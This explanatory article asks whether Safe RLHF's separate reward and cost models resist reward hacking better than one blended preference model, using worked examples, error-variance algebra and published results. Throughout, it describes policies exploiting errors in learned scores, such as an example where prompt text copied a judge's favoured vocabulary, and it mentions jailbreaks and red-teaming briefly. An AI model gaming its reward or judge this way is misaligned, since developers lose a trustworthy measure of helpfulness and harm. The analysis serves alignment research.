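# Do separate reward and cost models resist exploitation better than one blended preference model?

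## What are the two arrangements, and what counts as exploiting a learned score?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's judgments of its responses. Developers sample two responses to the same prompt, ask annotators which is better, and train a second network to predict their choices. They then train the language model to produce responses that the second network scores highly. Researchers call the language model in training the *policy*, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. They call the scoring network a *preference model* or *reward model*.

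Developers usually want a policy that is both helpful and harmless, but these aims conflict when a user asks for something dangerous. One arrangement combines both aims in a single learned score. The other learns a reward for helpfulness and a separate cost for harm, and combines them using a weight that changes during training. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) proposed this second arrangement for language models. Every learned score contains errors, and a policy can exploit them by drifting during training towards responses that score well because of those errors. Whether the second arrangement makes exploitation harder depends on how the scores are built.

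### From comparisons to a score

Nearly all preference models rest on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each response y to a prompt x gets one number, R(x, y), and the chance that an annotator prefers response A to response B depends only on the gap between their numbers:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(R(x, A) − R(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points about 95%.

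To build the scorer, Dai and colleagues took a pretrained language model, removed its final layer and put in a layer with a single output. Training then minimizes this loss over the annotated pairs:

reward loss = −log σ(R(x, chosen) − R(x, rejected))

If the model scores the chosen response two points above the rejected one, the loss on that pair is about 0.13. If it scores the chosen response two points below, the loss is about 2.13, and the resulting update raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's.

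The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding five points to the score of every response to a prompt changes no predicted preference, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two reward functions also lead to the same best policy if they differ only by a term that depends on the prompt alone. The zero point of an ordinary reward model is therefore arbitrary, which matters when someone wants to set a limit.

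The formula also assumes that one number per response is enough to determine preferences. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this among the model's assumptions and notes that real preferences often violate them.

With the score in hand, developers train the policy by reinforcement learning on this objective:

maximize E[R(x, y)] − β · KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

E is the average over prompts and the policy's responses. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from their starting values, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. In practice, each response loses β times the natural logarithm of how many times likelier it has become. With β at 0.1, a response that has become 22,000 times likelier loses one point.

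The penalty is there because the reward model learned from responses close to the starting policy and may be badly wrong about others. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) note that without the penalty, language models often learn to output nonsensical text.

### Splitting the labels

Before Safe RLHF, Anthropic had already collected helpfulness and harmlessness judgments separately for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). The paper found that preference models trained mainly on one quality did much worse than chance at judging the other. A model that does worse than chance ranks most pairs backwards, so the two qualities conflict and are not merely unrelated. Anthropic still went on to train policies on both kinds of data together, as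 *Constitutional AI* (2022) recounts, so separate labels do not require separate models.

In Safe RLHF, annotators first check a response against 14 categories of harm, such as violence, privacy violation and self-harm, and mark it safe only if it poses no risk in any of them. They then rank the responses to a prompt by helpfulness and, independently, by harmlessness.

Dai and colleagues illustrate the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness with the question "How to become a serial killer". Response A refuses and mentions the legal risks, while Response B answers more completely and is better structured. B is ranked higher for helpfulness and A for harmlessness, and A is labeled safe and B harmful. An annotator who has to give one overall preference must weigh helpfulness against harmlessness, and the dataset records only the final choice. If the annotator chooses A, the record looks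 the same as it would if A were simply the better-written answer.

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), the same group's dataset paper, adds a rule that any safe response must rank above any harmful one in the harmlessness ranking. This keeps the two kinds of harm judgment consistent.

### The cost model and its zero

The reward model R learns from the helpfulness rankings with the loss given above. The cost model C learns from the harmlessness data, with the direction reversed, so that the more harmful response should get the higher number. Its loss has an additional part:

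cost loss = −log σ(C(x, more harmful) − C(x, less harmful)) − log σ(s₁ · C(x, more harmful)) − log σ(s₂ · C(x, less harmful))

Here s₁ and s₂ are the safety labels of the two responses, +1 for harmful and −1 for safe. The first term is the usual comparison. The other two terms grow when a harmful response scores below zero or a safe one scores above zero. A safe response that scores −2 adds about 0.13 to the loss, and the same response would add about 2.13 if it scored +2.

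Dai and colleagues explain the extra terms with an imaginary response that sits on the border between safe and unsafe and has a cost of zero. Labeling a response harmful is then the same as judging it more harmful than the imaginary one, which has a Bradley–Terry probability of σ(C − 0). Labeling it safe is the same as judging it less harmful. The cost model therefore remains a Bradley–Terry model, with one fixed point of reference. Adding five points to every cost would not change the comparison term, but it would worsen the fit to the safety labels, so those labels tie zero to the boundary.

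The tie is statistical and can fail. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives a toy example in which a response labeled safe is often compared with other safe responses and judged the more harmful of the two. The comparisons raise its cost and the safety label lowers it. With about five responses per prompt, the cost ends up near +0.1, on the unsafe side. That result depends on counting the safety label only once per response but counting every comparison. The loss printed by Dai and colleagues includes safety terms for every pair, and the same arithmetic then gives a cost of about −0.45, which is still safe. The example is better evidence that the boundary is sensitive to how developers weight the terms than that Safe RLHF generally misplaces it.

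### A limit instead of a sum

A cost with a meaningful zero allows a different kind of objective. Ideally, Dai and colleagues would maximize expected reward while requiring C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every response the policy can give. Reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to guarantee that, so they constrain the average:

maximize E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ −d

The number d sets how strict the limit on average cost is. That limit was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. Limiting the average is weaker than the original requirement, because a policy can meet it while some of its responses remain harmful. The penalty on moving away from the starting policy also still applies, and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) includes it explicitly in the objective.

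The standard way to solve such a problem is to turn the limit into a price. This is the Lagrangian form:

min over policies, max over λ ≥ 0, of −E[R] + λ · (E[C] + d)

If the policy breaks the limit, the bracket is positive and the maximization over λ can make the whole expression arbitrarily large, so no policy that minimizes it will break the limit. If the policy is inside the limit, the bracket is negative, the best λ is zero, and only helpfulness counts. In practice, training alternates between updating the policy towards higher R − λC and adjusting λ, which goes up if the cost model's recent average output was over the limit and down if it was under.

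Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) grant in *Correlated Proxies* that constraints can stop an agent from misbehaving under a flawed reward, but argue that using them only moves the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying the constraints and weights.

### Four arrangements

Studies in this area compare four set-ups, which differ in more than one respect at a time.

| Arrangement | Labels | Learned scores | Weight on harm |
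|---|---|---|---|
| Blended RLHF | one overall preference | one model | implicit in each annotator's verdict |
| Fixed weighting | helpfulness and harm separately | R and C | a constant ν, chosen in advance |
| Safe RLHF | helpfulness and harm separately | R and C | a multiplier λ that moves during training |
| DPO | usually one overall preference | none outside the policy | implicit in each annotator's verdict |

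Switching from blended RLHF to fixed weighting changes both the labels and the number of models. The policy then trains on R − νC, which Dai and colleagues call reward shaping. Switching from fixed weighting to Safe RLHF changes only the multiplier, provided the experimenters keep the same R and C, so this is the cleanest comparison of the set.

Comparing blended RLHF directly with Safe RLHF changes the labels, models and multiplier at once. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) does this when it compares ordinary RLHF on single-preference data with Safe RLHF on two-preference data, and so do Ji and colleagues when they compare Safe RLHF with a policy trained on composite rankings. If Safe RLHF does better, the result shows that the combination works, but not which part is responsible.

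The comparison omits the case where separate labels are pooled to train one model, much as Anthropic did in 2022. Comparing that case with blended RLHF would show what separate labels contribute on their own. Separate models can also share training data. *Llama 2* (2023) describes one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, each trained on its own data plus some of the other's.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs a little more explanation, because it appears to have no learned score to exploit. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known fact about the RLHF objective. For any reward R, the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(R/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Read backwards, this says that every policy implies a reward:

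R(x, y) = β · log(policy(y) / starting policy(y)) + a term that depends only on x

The last term cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, since only differences count there. What remains is a loss that developers can apply directly to the policy:

DPO loss = −log σ(β · log(policy(chosen) / start(chosen)) − β · log(policy(rejected) / start(rejected)))

DPO drops the separate network and the reinforcement learning, but keeps a learned score inside the policy. That score can still be over-optimized. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites work in which true quality rose and then fell as optimization increased, both with direct methods and with RLHF that uses a reward model. A comparison between ordinary DPO and Safe RLHF varies the training algorithm as well as everything in the table.

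### What counts as exploitation

Exploitation, also called reward hacking or overoptimization, occurs when a policy's learned score keeps rising while its quality, as rated by a more trusted judge, stalls or falls. The judge may be a panel of people or a stronger model whose scores are treated as the truth. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al., 2022) made the use of a stronger model standard. With a cost model, exploitation means that measured cost keeps falling while actual harm does not.

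A typical case begins with a correlation, such as annotators tending to prefer answers in an authoritative tone, perhaps because those answers were more often right. The reward model may then learn to score the tone, and the policy can raise its score by sounding authoritative whether or not it is right. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists tone and formatting among the easily learned features that optimization targets. A cost model could make a comparable error by treating cautionary phrasing as safety, so that a harmful answer with a warning attached passes as harmless.

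An error in a learned score can be exploited only if it favors particular responses that the policy can learn to produce. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the simplest example of an error that can't be exploited, a score that is too high by the same amount for every response. This score still ranks all the responses correctly, so optimizing it does no damage.

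Researchers define exploitation differently. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022) call a proxy unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward, and they prove that almost no proxy meets this condition across all possible policies. Neither arrangement can therefore guarantee immunity, so they can only be compared by how well they resist exploitation. Laidlaw and colleagues count a policy as hacking only if its true reward ends up below that of the policy it started from. By their definition, a model that gains true reward and then loses half of that gain has not hacked the proxy, even though its later training made it worse.

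Exploitation should include stalling because a gain in the score can be spurious even when nothing gets worse. Wahi reports that, after an automatic prompt revision, a judge's pass rate for a system's explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0% because the new prompt copied vocabulary the judge favored. The system's precision at identifying defects, which was its actual task, did not change.

#### Imbalance and jailbreaks

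A model can be far too cautious or far too permissive without exploiting a learned score. Suppose the reward score R and the cost score C are both perfectly accurate. For a harmless question, a plain answer has R = 3 and C = −1, and a refusal has R = 0 and C = −4, since saying nothing is safer still. For a dangerous question, the full answer has R = 3 and C = 3, and the refusal scores as before. With a fixed weight of 0.5 on cost, the policy does best by answering the harmless question and refusing the dangerous one. At a weight of 2 it does best by refusing both, and at 0.1 by answering both. Because the scores are accurate, these last two failures come only from a badly chosen weight.

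Some authors would still call this a faulty proxy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites a taxonomy by Pan and colleagues in which misweighting is one of three kinds of misspecified reward. That usage is reasonable if the true objective is a single overall preference with one correct weight. But a comparison of one score with two needs the narrower usage, because otherwise any policy that balances the two aims differently would count as more or less "hacked".

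With two models, an experimenter can check R against a trusted judge of helpfulness and C against a trusted judge of harm. A blended model doesn't allow these separate checks. If a policy trained on it turns out too permissive, the annotators may have cared more about helpfulness, or the model may have learned their preferences incorrectly, and the experimenter can't tell which from the score alone.

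A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to do what its training was meant to prevent. Its writer looks for a weakness in the policy after training has ended, whereas exploitation happens during training, as the policy learns to take advantage of a weakness in the score. Casper and colleagues treat the two separately and point out that even a policy trained on a perfect reward signal can fail against an adversary. A jailbreak rate, whether high or low, therefore doesn't establish whether the policy exploited its cost model.

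## What does separating the scores change in the objective, and what does it leave the same?

Safe RLHF trains two scoring models, but its policy gets only one number for each response, R − λC. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) describes this as reinforcement learning with a new reward function. So separating the models doesn't stop the policy from exploiting an error that ends up in that number. It can change which errors end up there and how easily people can find them.

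### One number at a fixed weight

Hold λ constant for now. Putting R − λC in place of R in the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives:

best policy(y) = starting policy(y) · exp((R(x, y) − λC(x, y)) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* that this holds for any λ.

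To illustrate the formula, suppose a policy can respond to a dangerous prompt in three ways and starts out equally likely to choose each.

| Response | R | True C | R − C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Safe answer | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Harmful answer | 2 | +3 | −1 |

With β = 1 and λ = 1, the three responses get weights of e², e² and e^(−1), or 7.39, 7.39 and 0.37. The best policy refuses about 49% of the time, gives the safe answer equally often, and gives the harmful answer about 2% of the time.

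Replacing the two models with one blended model that scores the responses 2, 2 and −1 gives the same policy, because the formula doesn't depend on how many networks produced each score. The same is true for any R, C and λ.

Annotators giving one overall verdict might weigh harm differently from prompt to prompt, tolerating a little risk in a medical answer but none in an answer about weapons. A blended model can learn this pattern. Safe RLHF uses the same λ for every prompt at any given point in training, so it can reproduce the pattern only if the cost model's scores already reflect it.

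Although λ changes during training, each update to the model under the Lagrangian method is identical to an update under fixed weighting with the current λ as the weight (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025, *Position*). Fixed weighting is the case where the step size for λ is zero.

### When a constant weight solves the constrained problem

The best policy for any fixed weight also solves the constrained problem for some cost limit. The policy in the example has an expected cost of about −1.39. No other policy with that cost or less can have a higher reward after the KL penalty, because it would also score higher on the combined objective, which this policy already maximizes.

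It is harder to show that every limit has a matching weight. Huang and colleagues show that one exists if at least one policy meets the limit with room to spare. To state the result, define

D(λ) = the highest value any policy can reach on E[R] − β · KL − λ · (E[C] + d)

Under that condition, the lowest value of D(λ) over all λ ≥ 0 equals the best value of the constrained problem, a property called *strong duality*. The λ that minimizes D is the matching weight, and the best policy at that weight solves the constrained problem. The best policy at an arbitrary λ also solves the problem for some limit, but that limit may not be the one the developers wanted.

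Finding the right weight is fairly easy in principle. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* proves that the best policy's expected cost never rises as the weight λ rises, so a binary search can find it. If the right weight is above zero, the expected cost equals the limit.

Huang and colleagues tried this with the published Safe RLHF reward and cost models. They scored 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, used those scores to compute a λ for each of eight safety margins, and trained one policy with each λ held constant. The measured safety improvements were close to the predicted ones. The same cost model was used for both the predictions and the measurements, so the result supports the duality argument but isn't evidence about real harm.

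*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post on reinforcement learning with several reward functions, explains that without a term like the KL penalty, many policies are generally best at the optimal multiplier, and some of them break the limit. In the three-response example, without the penalty and with a limit of 0 on average cost, the best policy gives the safe answer three quarters of the time and the harmful answer one quarter. The matching weight is 0.25, and at that weight both answers score 1.25, so a policy that always gave the harmful answer would score as well as the correct mixture. The KL penalty breaks this tie by making only one policy best.

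The proof also allows the policy to be any probability distribution, whereas a neural network can represent only some of them. Ramirez and colleagues show how a fixed weight can fail when a problem isn't convex. In their example, the goal is to minimize cos(x) for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin(x) at or below some ε between 0 and 1. The solution is x = arcsin(ε). Minimizing cos(x) + c · sin(x) instead gives π/2 for any c below 1 and 0 for any c above 1. No weight gives a point in between, so none recovers the constrained solution. The close match in Huang and colleagues' experiment suggests that language models aren't badly affected by this, at least at 7 billion parameters and with one constraint. Experiments are needed to determine whether changing the multiplier during training still produces a better policy than keeping it constant.

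### What the policy can exploit

Write each learned score as the truth plus an error:

learned R = true R + e_R

learned C = true C + e_C

The number that reaches the policy is then

learned R − λ · learned C = (true R − λ · true C) + (e_R − λ · e_C)

The last bracket is the part the policy can exploit. In the formula for the best policy, it makes each response's weight exp((e_R − λe_C)/β) times its correct value, before rescaling. With β and λ both at 1, a cost score that is four points too low multiplies a response's weight by e⁴, or about 55.

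Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyze panels of judges in much the same way, setting aside any error that is equal for all responses to a prompt. Such an error does no harm to R − λC at a fixed weight either. It can do harm when a limit on average cost determines the weight, because a cost model that scores every response three points too low also lowers the measured average by three points.

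Their judges all rate the same quality, while R and C rate different ones, so the comparison below applies textbook algebra to a case their paper doesn't treat. Let σ_R and σ_C be the standard deviations of the two errors across responses to a prompt, and ρ the correlation between them. Then

Var(e_R − λe_C) = σ_R² + λ²σ_C² − 2λρσ_Rσ_C

If the combined error follows a bell curve centered on zero and is unrelated to the responses' true quality, training to the optimum moves the curve's center to Var/β. With a variance of 2 and β = 1, the trained policy's average score is two points too high. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) derive a similar expression in a different way in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*. They recommend lowering a response's reward by σ²/(2β) if the reward model's uncertainty about that response is bell-shaped with variance σ².

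Now take a blended model whose error has standard deviation σ_B, and suppose it aims at the same balance between help and harm and uses the same scale. Two models leave less to exploit only if

σ_R² + λ²σ_C² − 2λρσ_Rσ_C < σ_B²

Suppose that λ and all three standard deviations equal 1. The blended model's variance is 1, and the pair's is 2 − 2ρ.

| Correlation between the errors | Variance with two models | Variance with one blended model |
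|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 3 | 1 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 1 |

If the reward and cost models' errors are unrelated and each model is only as accurate as the blended one, splitting the score doubles the exploitable variance. The separate models may well be more accurate, since each has a narrower question to learn, but each would need an error below about 71% of the blended model's for the split to reduce the variance.

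The sign of the correlation also matters. If both models give inflated scores to long, detailed answers, much of the inflation cancels when C is subtracted from R. But if a calm professional tone raises R and lowers C, a policy that learns the tone benefits from both errors. The reverse holds when developers average several judges that score the same quality, where the variance in Afrin and Shihab's formula rises with correlation.

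We can't tell from ranking accuracy which case applies. In the first round of Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues measured 78% for the reward model and 74% for the cost model on test pairs. Those figures don't show how large the errors were or whether both models made them on the same responses. The two models learned from the same question-and-answer pairs, so some correlation between their errors would be unsurprising, but it could be positive or negative.

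A second model can also be worse than the first. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained one reward model on overall preferences and another on ratings of attributes such as helpfulness and verbosity, for which good data are scarcer. They used the combined scores to pick the best of up to 405 responses. A stronger model judged these picks worse than those of the preference model alone, and the researchers blame the weaker attribute model. The combination did better when they used it for reinforcement learning.

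The same researchers then trained one shared network to produce both the overall score and the attribute scores. The overall score became more robust, and using it alone worked about as well as averaging it with the attribute scores. Separate labels can therefore help even when only one score is used to train the policy. Their theory assumes that the attributes tend to rise with overall preference, but harmlessness often conflicts with helpfulness.

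### The example with an error in the cost model

In the example with three responses, with β and λ still at 1, the cost model could make a single four-point mistake in either direction. It could miss the harm and give the harmful answer a cost of −1 instead of +3, or raise a false alarm and give the safe answer a cost of +3 instead of −1.

| Cost model | Refusal | Safe answer | Harmful answer | Learned expected cost | True expected cost |
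|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 49% | 49% | 2% | −1.4 | −1.4 |
| Missed harm | 21% | 21% | 58% | −1.2 | +1.1 |
| False alarm | 94% | 2% | 5% | −1.7 | −1.8 |

When the cost model misses the harm, the policy gives the harmful answer more than half the time, yet its learned expected cost is still well below zero. An adjustable multiplier would respond to the −1.2, not the +1.1.

The false alarm nearly eliminates the safe answer, and average true reward falls from 0.54 to 0.11. The share of harmful answers also rises from 2.4% to 4.7%, because part of the share lost by the safe answer goes to the harmful one. Even in this simple case, an overly cautious cost model doesn't always make the answers safer.

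A blended model can make the same mistakes. If it scores the harmful answer 3 instead of −1, the harmful answer again has a 58% probability. If it scores the safe answer −2 instead of 2, refusal again has a 94% probability.

Huang and colleagues assume that the truly best policy still meets the limit when the learned safety model scores it. Under that assumption, they prove that errors in the reward model reduce the policy's true objective by an amount that scales with those errors, while errors in the safety model cause a breach of the limit that scales with theirs. Separation would then seem to contain the damage from each model's errors. But Du and colleagues call the assumption hard to verify, and the false alarm violates it. With a limit of −1.39, the best policy under true costs only just complies, and the faulty cost model gives it an average cost of about +0.56. Training would reject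 that policy, so an error in the cost model would reduce helpfulness.

### What separation adds

Separating the scores makes errors easier to locate. Someone with a trusted judge of harm can compare the cost model's −1 with the judge's +3 and see that the cost model is wrong. In the blended version, the harmful answer leads the safe one by one point, the same lead it would have if the annotators had ignored harm. An auditor would need to know how much weight the annotators meant to give harm before calling that score a mistake.

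The trusted judge is essential because R and C can't check each other. A high reward alongside a high cost doesn't signal an error, since a well-written answer to a dangerous question should get both. Disagreement between judges that score the same quality is a warning, but Afrin and Shihab prove that even then, the scores alone can't reveal an error that all the judges share.

Separation also lets developers state a limit. Ramirez and colleagues argue that a stated limit is a claim other people can check and contest, and that relaxing it is visible. Lowering a penalty coefficient relaxes the requirement just as much but can look like routine tuning. This is a good argument for using constraints when a requirement is non-negotiable, which is the only case they make it for. However, the limit is still in the cost model's units. After the missed harm, the policy meets a limit of −1 according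 to the cost model, but its true cost exceeds that limit by about two points.

Huang and colleagues instead define the limit as a required improvement in safety over the starting policy. Adding a constant to the cost of every response to a prompt then doesn't change whether a policy meets the limit, so the cost model doesn't need a meaningful zero. This guarantee is weaker, though, because a policy can be much safer than a very unsafe starting policy and still be unsafe.

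Separating the scores also changes the labels. Annotators no longer have to decide for themselves how much harm to accept in a helpful answer, and developers can try a new balance by changing λ instead of collecting new labels. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that when judgments rest on different criteria, a single Bradley–Terry score ranks responses by *Borda count*, the average probability that a response beats the alternatives. That ranking may not reflect how strongly an annotator feels about any one comparison.

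Suppose annotators never make mistakes, half the comparisons among the three responses are about helpfulness and half are about harmlessness, and one model learns from all of them. The helpfulness comparisons rank the harmful answer first and the refusal last, while the harmlessness comparisons do the opposite. Each response wins half its comparisons, so all three get the same score. If the share of helpfulness comparisons rises to 51%, the harmful answer comes first, whether its true cost is 3 or 300. Keeping the labels separate and training a cost model on the harm judgments avoids this, but the cost model will still have a similar problem if annotators disagree about what counts as harmful.

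## What did Safe RLHF find when it replaced two labels with one?

Dai and colleagues ran their experiments in 2023 on Alpaca-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model trained on about 52,000 examples to follow instructions. They chose it partly because it could give both harmful and harmless answers to the same prompt, so annotators could compare them.

They trained it in three rounds. In each round, they sampled three to six responses per prompt from the current policy and had annotators label them. They then trained a new reward model and a new cost model, both starting from the pretrained LLaMA-7B, and used both models to train the policy. Before the second and third rounds, they also tried to provoke harmful answers from the current policy, a practice called *red-teaming*. This supplied 464 of the training prompts in round two and 636 in round three.

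Human annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% for Beaver-v3, the policy produced by round three. Human raters also put Beaver-v3 above Alpaca-7B by 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, those gaps correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of head-to-head comparisons.

These gains came from the whole procedure, including red-teaming and repeated retraining. Dai and colleagues ran a smaller experiment to find out what the separate labels contributed.

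### One overall preference

Safe RLHF asked annotators for a single overall preference between each pair of responses from round one. It then trained one reward model on those preferences and used that model to train Alpaca-7B with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF.

Annotators agreed with each other less often when they gave a single overall preference (61.65%) than when they judged helpfulness (69.00%) and safety (66.53%) separately. These differences are larger than they look, because two people choosing at random between two responses would agree half the time. If each comparison has a right answer and each annotator independently finds it with probability p, two annotators agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Under these assumptions, the reported rates imply that annotators were right about 74% of the time on overall preference,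 81% on helpfulness and 79% on safety.

That calculation treats all disagreement as error, but two annotators can read both responses correctly and still disagree about which is better overall because one cares more about harm. This probably accounts for some of the disagreement over single preferences, and asking separate questions removes that kind of disagreement from the labels.

The advantage in agreement may also be fragile. Ji and colleagues used the same two-part labeling for BeaverTails and reported 62.39% agreement on helpfulness and 60.91% on harmlessness, an average of 61.65%. Agreement on whether a single response was safe was much higher, at 81.68%. Dai and colleagues made the fairer comparison, since their annotators judged the same responses under both schemes, but agreement under two-part labeling differed between the two datasets about as much as it did between the two schemes.

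Dai and colleagues also report that, in checks on 10% of the data, the researchers' average approval of the labels fell from at least 90% with separate labels to below 80% with single preferences. The 90% partly reflects the process, because the researchers accepted a batch of labels only if they agreed with at least 90% of the sample. The drop still suggests that annotators found it harder to apply the researchers' idea of a good overall response than the two separate definitions. But early discussions with the annotation team showed that annotators could also struggle to keep the two qualities apart, and the researchers wrote two guides to help them.

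The policy trained on single preferences became notably more helpful than Alpaca-7B, but its harmlessness improved significantly less than under Safe RLHF. Dai and colleagues used GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to judge this comparison. For harmlessness, they instructed it to favor a response that "follows the user's instructions and provides harmless information", and to expect more helpful information from a response that was already safe. The harmlessness results therefore partly reflect helpfulness. This probably didn't create the gap in harmlessness, since it should have favored the single-preference policy, which had mainly gained in helpfulness, but it makes the size of the gap hard to interpret.

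### The same comparison on newer models

The group repeated the comparison in 2024 with a new dataset that had both kinds of preference for the same responses. *PKU-SafeRLHF* reports how often each trained policy beat its own starting model in comparisons. The three starting models came from successive generations of Meta's Llama.

| Starting model | Helpfulness, one preference | Helpfulness, two preferences | Harmlessness, one preference | Harmlessness, two preferences |
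|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca1 | 81.4% | 87.3% | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| Alpaca2 | 84.3% | 87.4% | 88.6% | 94.0% |
| Alpaca3 | 82.5% | 87.8% | 86.8% | 92.5% |

Safe RLHF with two preferences won more often in all six comparisons, but the pattern differs from the one in 2023. On Alpaca1, its advantage was only 0.4 points in harmlessness and 5.9 in helpfulness. On the newer models, its harmlessness advantage was between five and six points. So, at least with these data, training on a single preference did not always produce a much less harmless model than training on two.

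The quality of the data seems to have mattered more than the split. In the same experiment, Safe RLHF trained on the two-preference labels from BeaverTails did worse on both helpfulness and harmlessness, for all three models, than ordinary RLHF trained on the new single preferences. On Alpaca2, Safe RLHF won 63.8% of the harmlessness comparisons, against 88.6% for the single-preference policy. The datasets differ in several ways. The newer one drew its responses from all three models and combined human and AI annotation, while the original BeaverTails responses came from Alpaca-7B alone. This evidence suggests that a developer choosing between better data and separate scores should start with the data.

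### A classifier in place of the cost model

Dai and colleagues also tested a version that kept the separate scores but learned the cost differently. They trained an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response was safe and used its raw output as the cost. In GPT-4 evaluations, this improved harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did.

One likely reason is that a classifier learns only whether a response is safe or harmful. In round one, both responses were harmful in about 44% of pairs, and both were safe in another 41%. The safety labels in those pairs are identical, so they don't show which response is worse. A classifier can score a rude remark and instructions for a serious crime as equally harmful without misclassifying either. A policy that can't yet answer safely then gets little reward for becoming less harmful. The full cost model also learns from harmlessness comparisons, which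 show when one harmful response is worse than another.

The researchers also trained a model on the harmlessness comparisons alone, without the safety labels. It correctly predicted 69.5% of held-out comparisons but only 55.4% of safety labels. The round-one cost model, trained on both kinds of data, predicted 74.47% of comparisons and 95.62% of safety labels. The first model's poor result on safety labels is unsurprising because comparisons alone don't fix the zero point. But adding the safety labels also raised accuracy on comparisons by about five percentage points, which supports training one cost model on both.

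So having two scoring models isn't enough by itself. The classifier version also had two, and it did badly because its cost scores measured harm poorly. It is unclear whether its policy exploited the classifier. Training on a classifier's raw output rewards responses for looking unmistakably safe, and a policy might achieve that through wording alone. But a weak training signal would also explain the result.

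### Why blended labels can mislead

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that influences a judgment but isn't part of the model's input, such as the annotator's identity or the weight they gave to harm. When developers pool helpfulness and harmlessness judgments without marking which is which, the question the annotator was answering is also hidden context.

To measure the effect, they fine-tuned three preference models from LLaMA-2-7B: one on Anthropic's helpfulness judgments, one on its harmlessness judgments, and one on both. They then used each model to score 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts. Each pair had a safe response and a harmful one that the jailbreak had produced. Their jailbreak rate is the share of pairs in which the model scored the harmful response higher. They also measured how often each model picked the more helpful response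 to ordinary prompts.

| Training data | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model scored the harmful response higher in 47 of the 187 pairs. The harmlessness model did so in only seven, but was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. A policy trained against the pooled model would therefore earn a higher score for the harmful response on roughly a quarter of these prompts. This result is more relevant to exploitation than an ordinary jailbreak rate because it measures errors in the score itself, but Siththaranjan and colleagues did not train a policy on that score.

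The researchers also had to alter the data to produce a clear effect. In Anthropic's original dataset, most prompts with helpfulness labels were harmless requests, and most prompts with harmlessness labels were attempts to provoke harm. A model trained on the pooled data could therefore use the type of prompt to determine which quality to score. To prevent this, the researchers used GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. GPT-3.5 agreed with the original annotator 63% of the time when asked to apply the same standard, so the relabeling also added noise.

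One point in favor of blended models is that a single model can learn when harm or helpfulness should dominate if the prompt reveals it. This becomes difficult when annotators label similar prompts according to different priorities. An annotator giving an overall verdict may handle dangerous prompts sensibly, so the 25.1% shouldn't be taken as an estimate for the single-preference model in Safe RLHF.

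Siththaranjan and colleagues then tried to fix the pooled model without separating the labels. Their method, *distributional preference learning*, predicts a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single number. A helpful but harmful response gets a wide range because the training judgments conflict. Ranking responses by the bottom 1% of the range penalizes that disagreement. One version of the method cut the jailbreak rate from 32.1% to 13.4%, while helpfulness accuracy stayed at 66.2%. The other cut the rate from 30.5% to 20.3%, but helpfulness accuracy fell by two points.

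A single model can thus recover some of what pooling loses. The researchers point out that developers could also train separate helpfulness and harmlessness models and combine them, if they had recorded which of the two each label measured. The researchers didn't test that combination, so it has no jailbreak rate to compare with the 13.4%.

### What the ablation can show about exploitation

The single-preference policy in Safe RLHF could have lagged in harmlessness because its annotators accepted some harm in exchange for a good answer, because noisy labels made its reward model inaccurate, or because the policy exploited the reward model's errors.

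To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to plot each policy's learned score against a trusted judge's ratings throughout training, which Dai and colleagues did not do. If the blended score and the judge's overall rating rose together while harm stayed high, the annotators' priorities would be the likely cause. If the learned score kept rising after the judge's rating had stalled, the policy would be exploiting the model.

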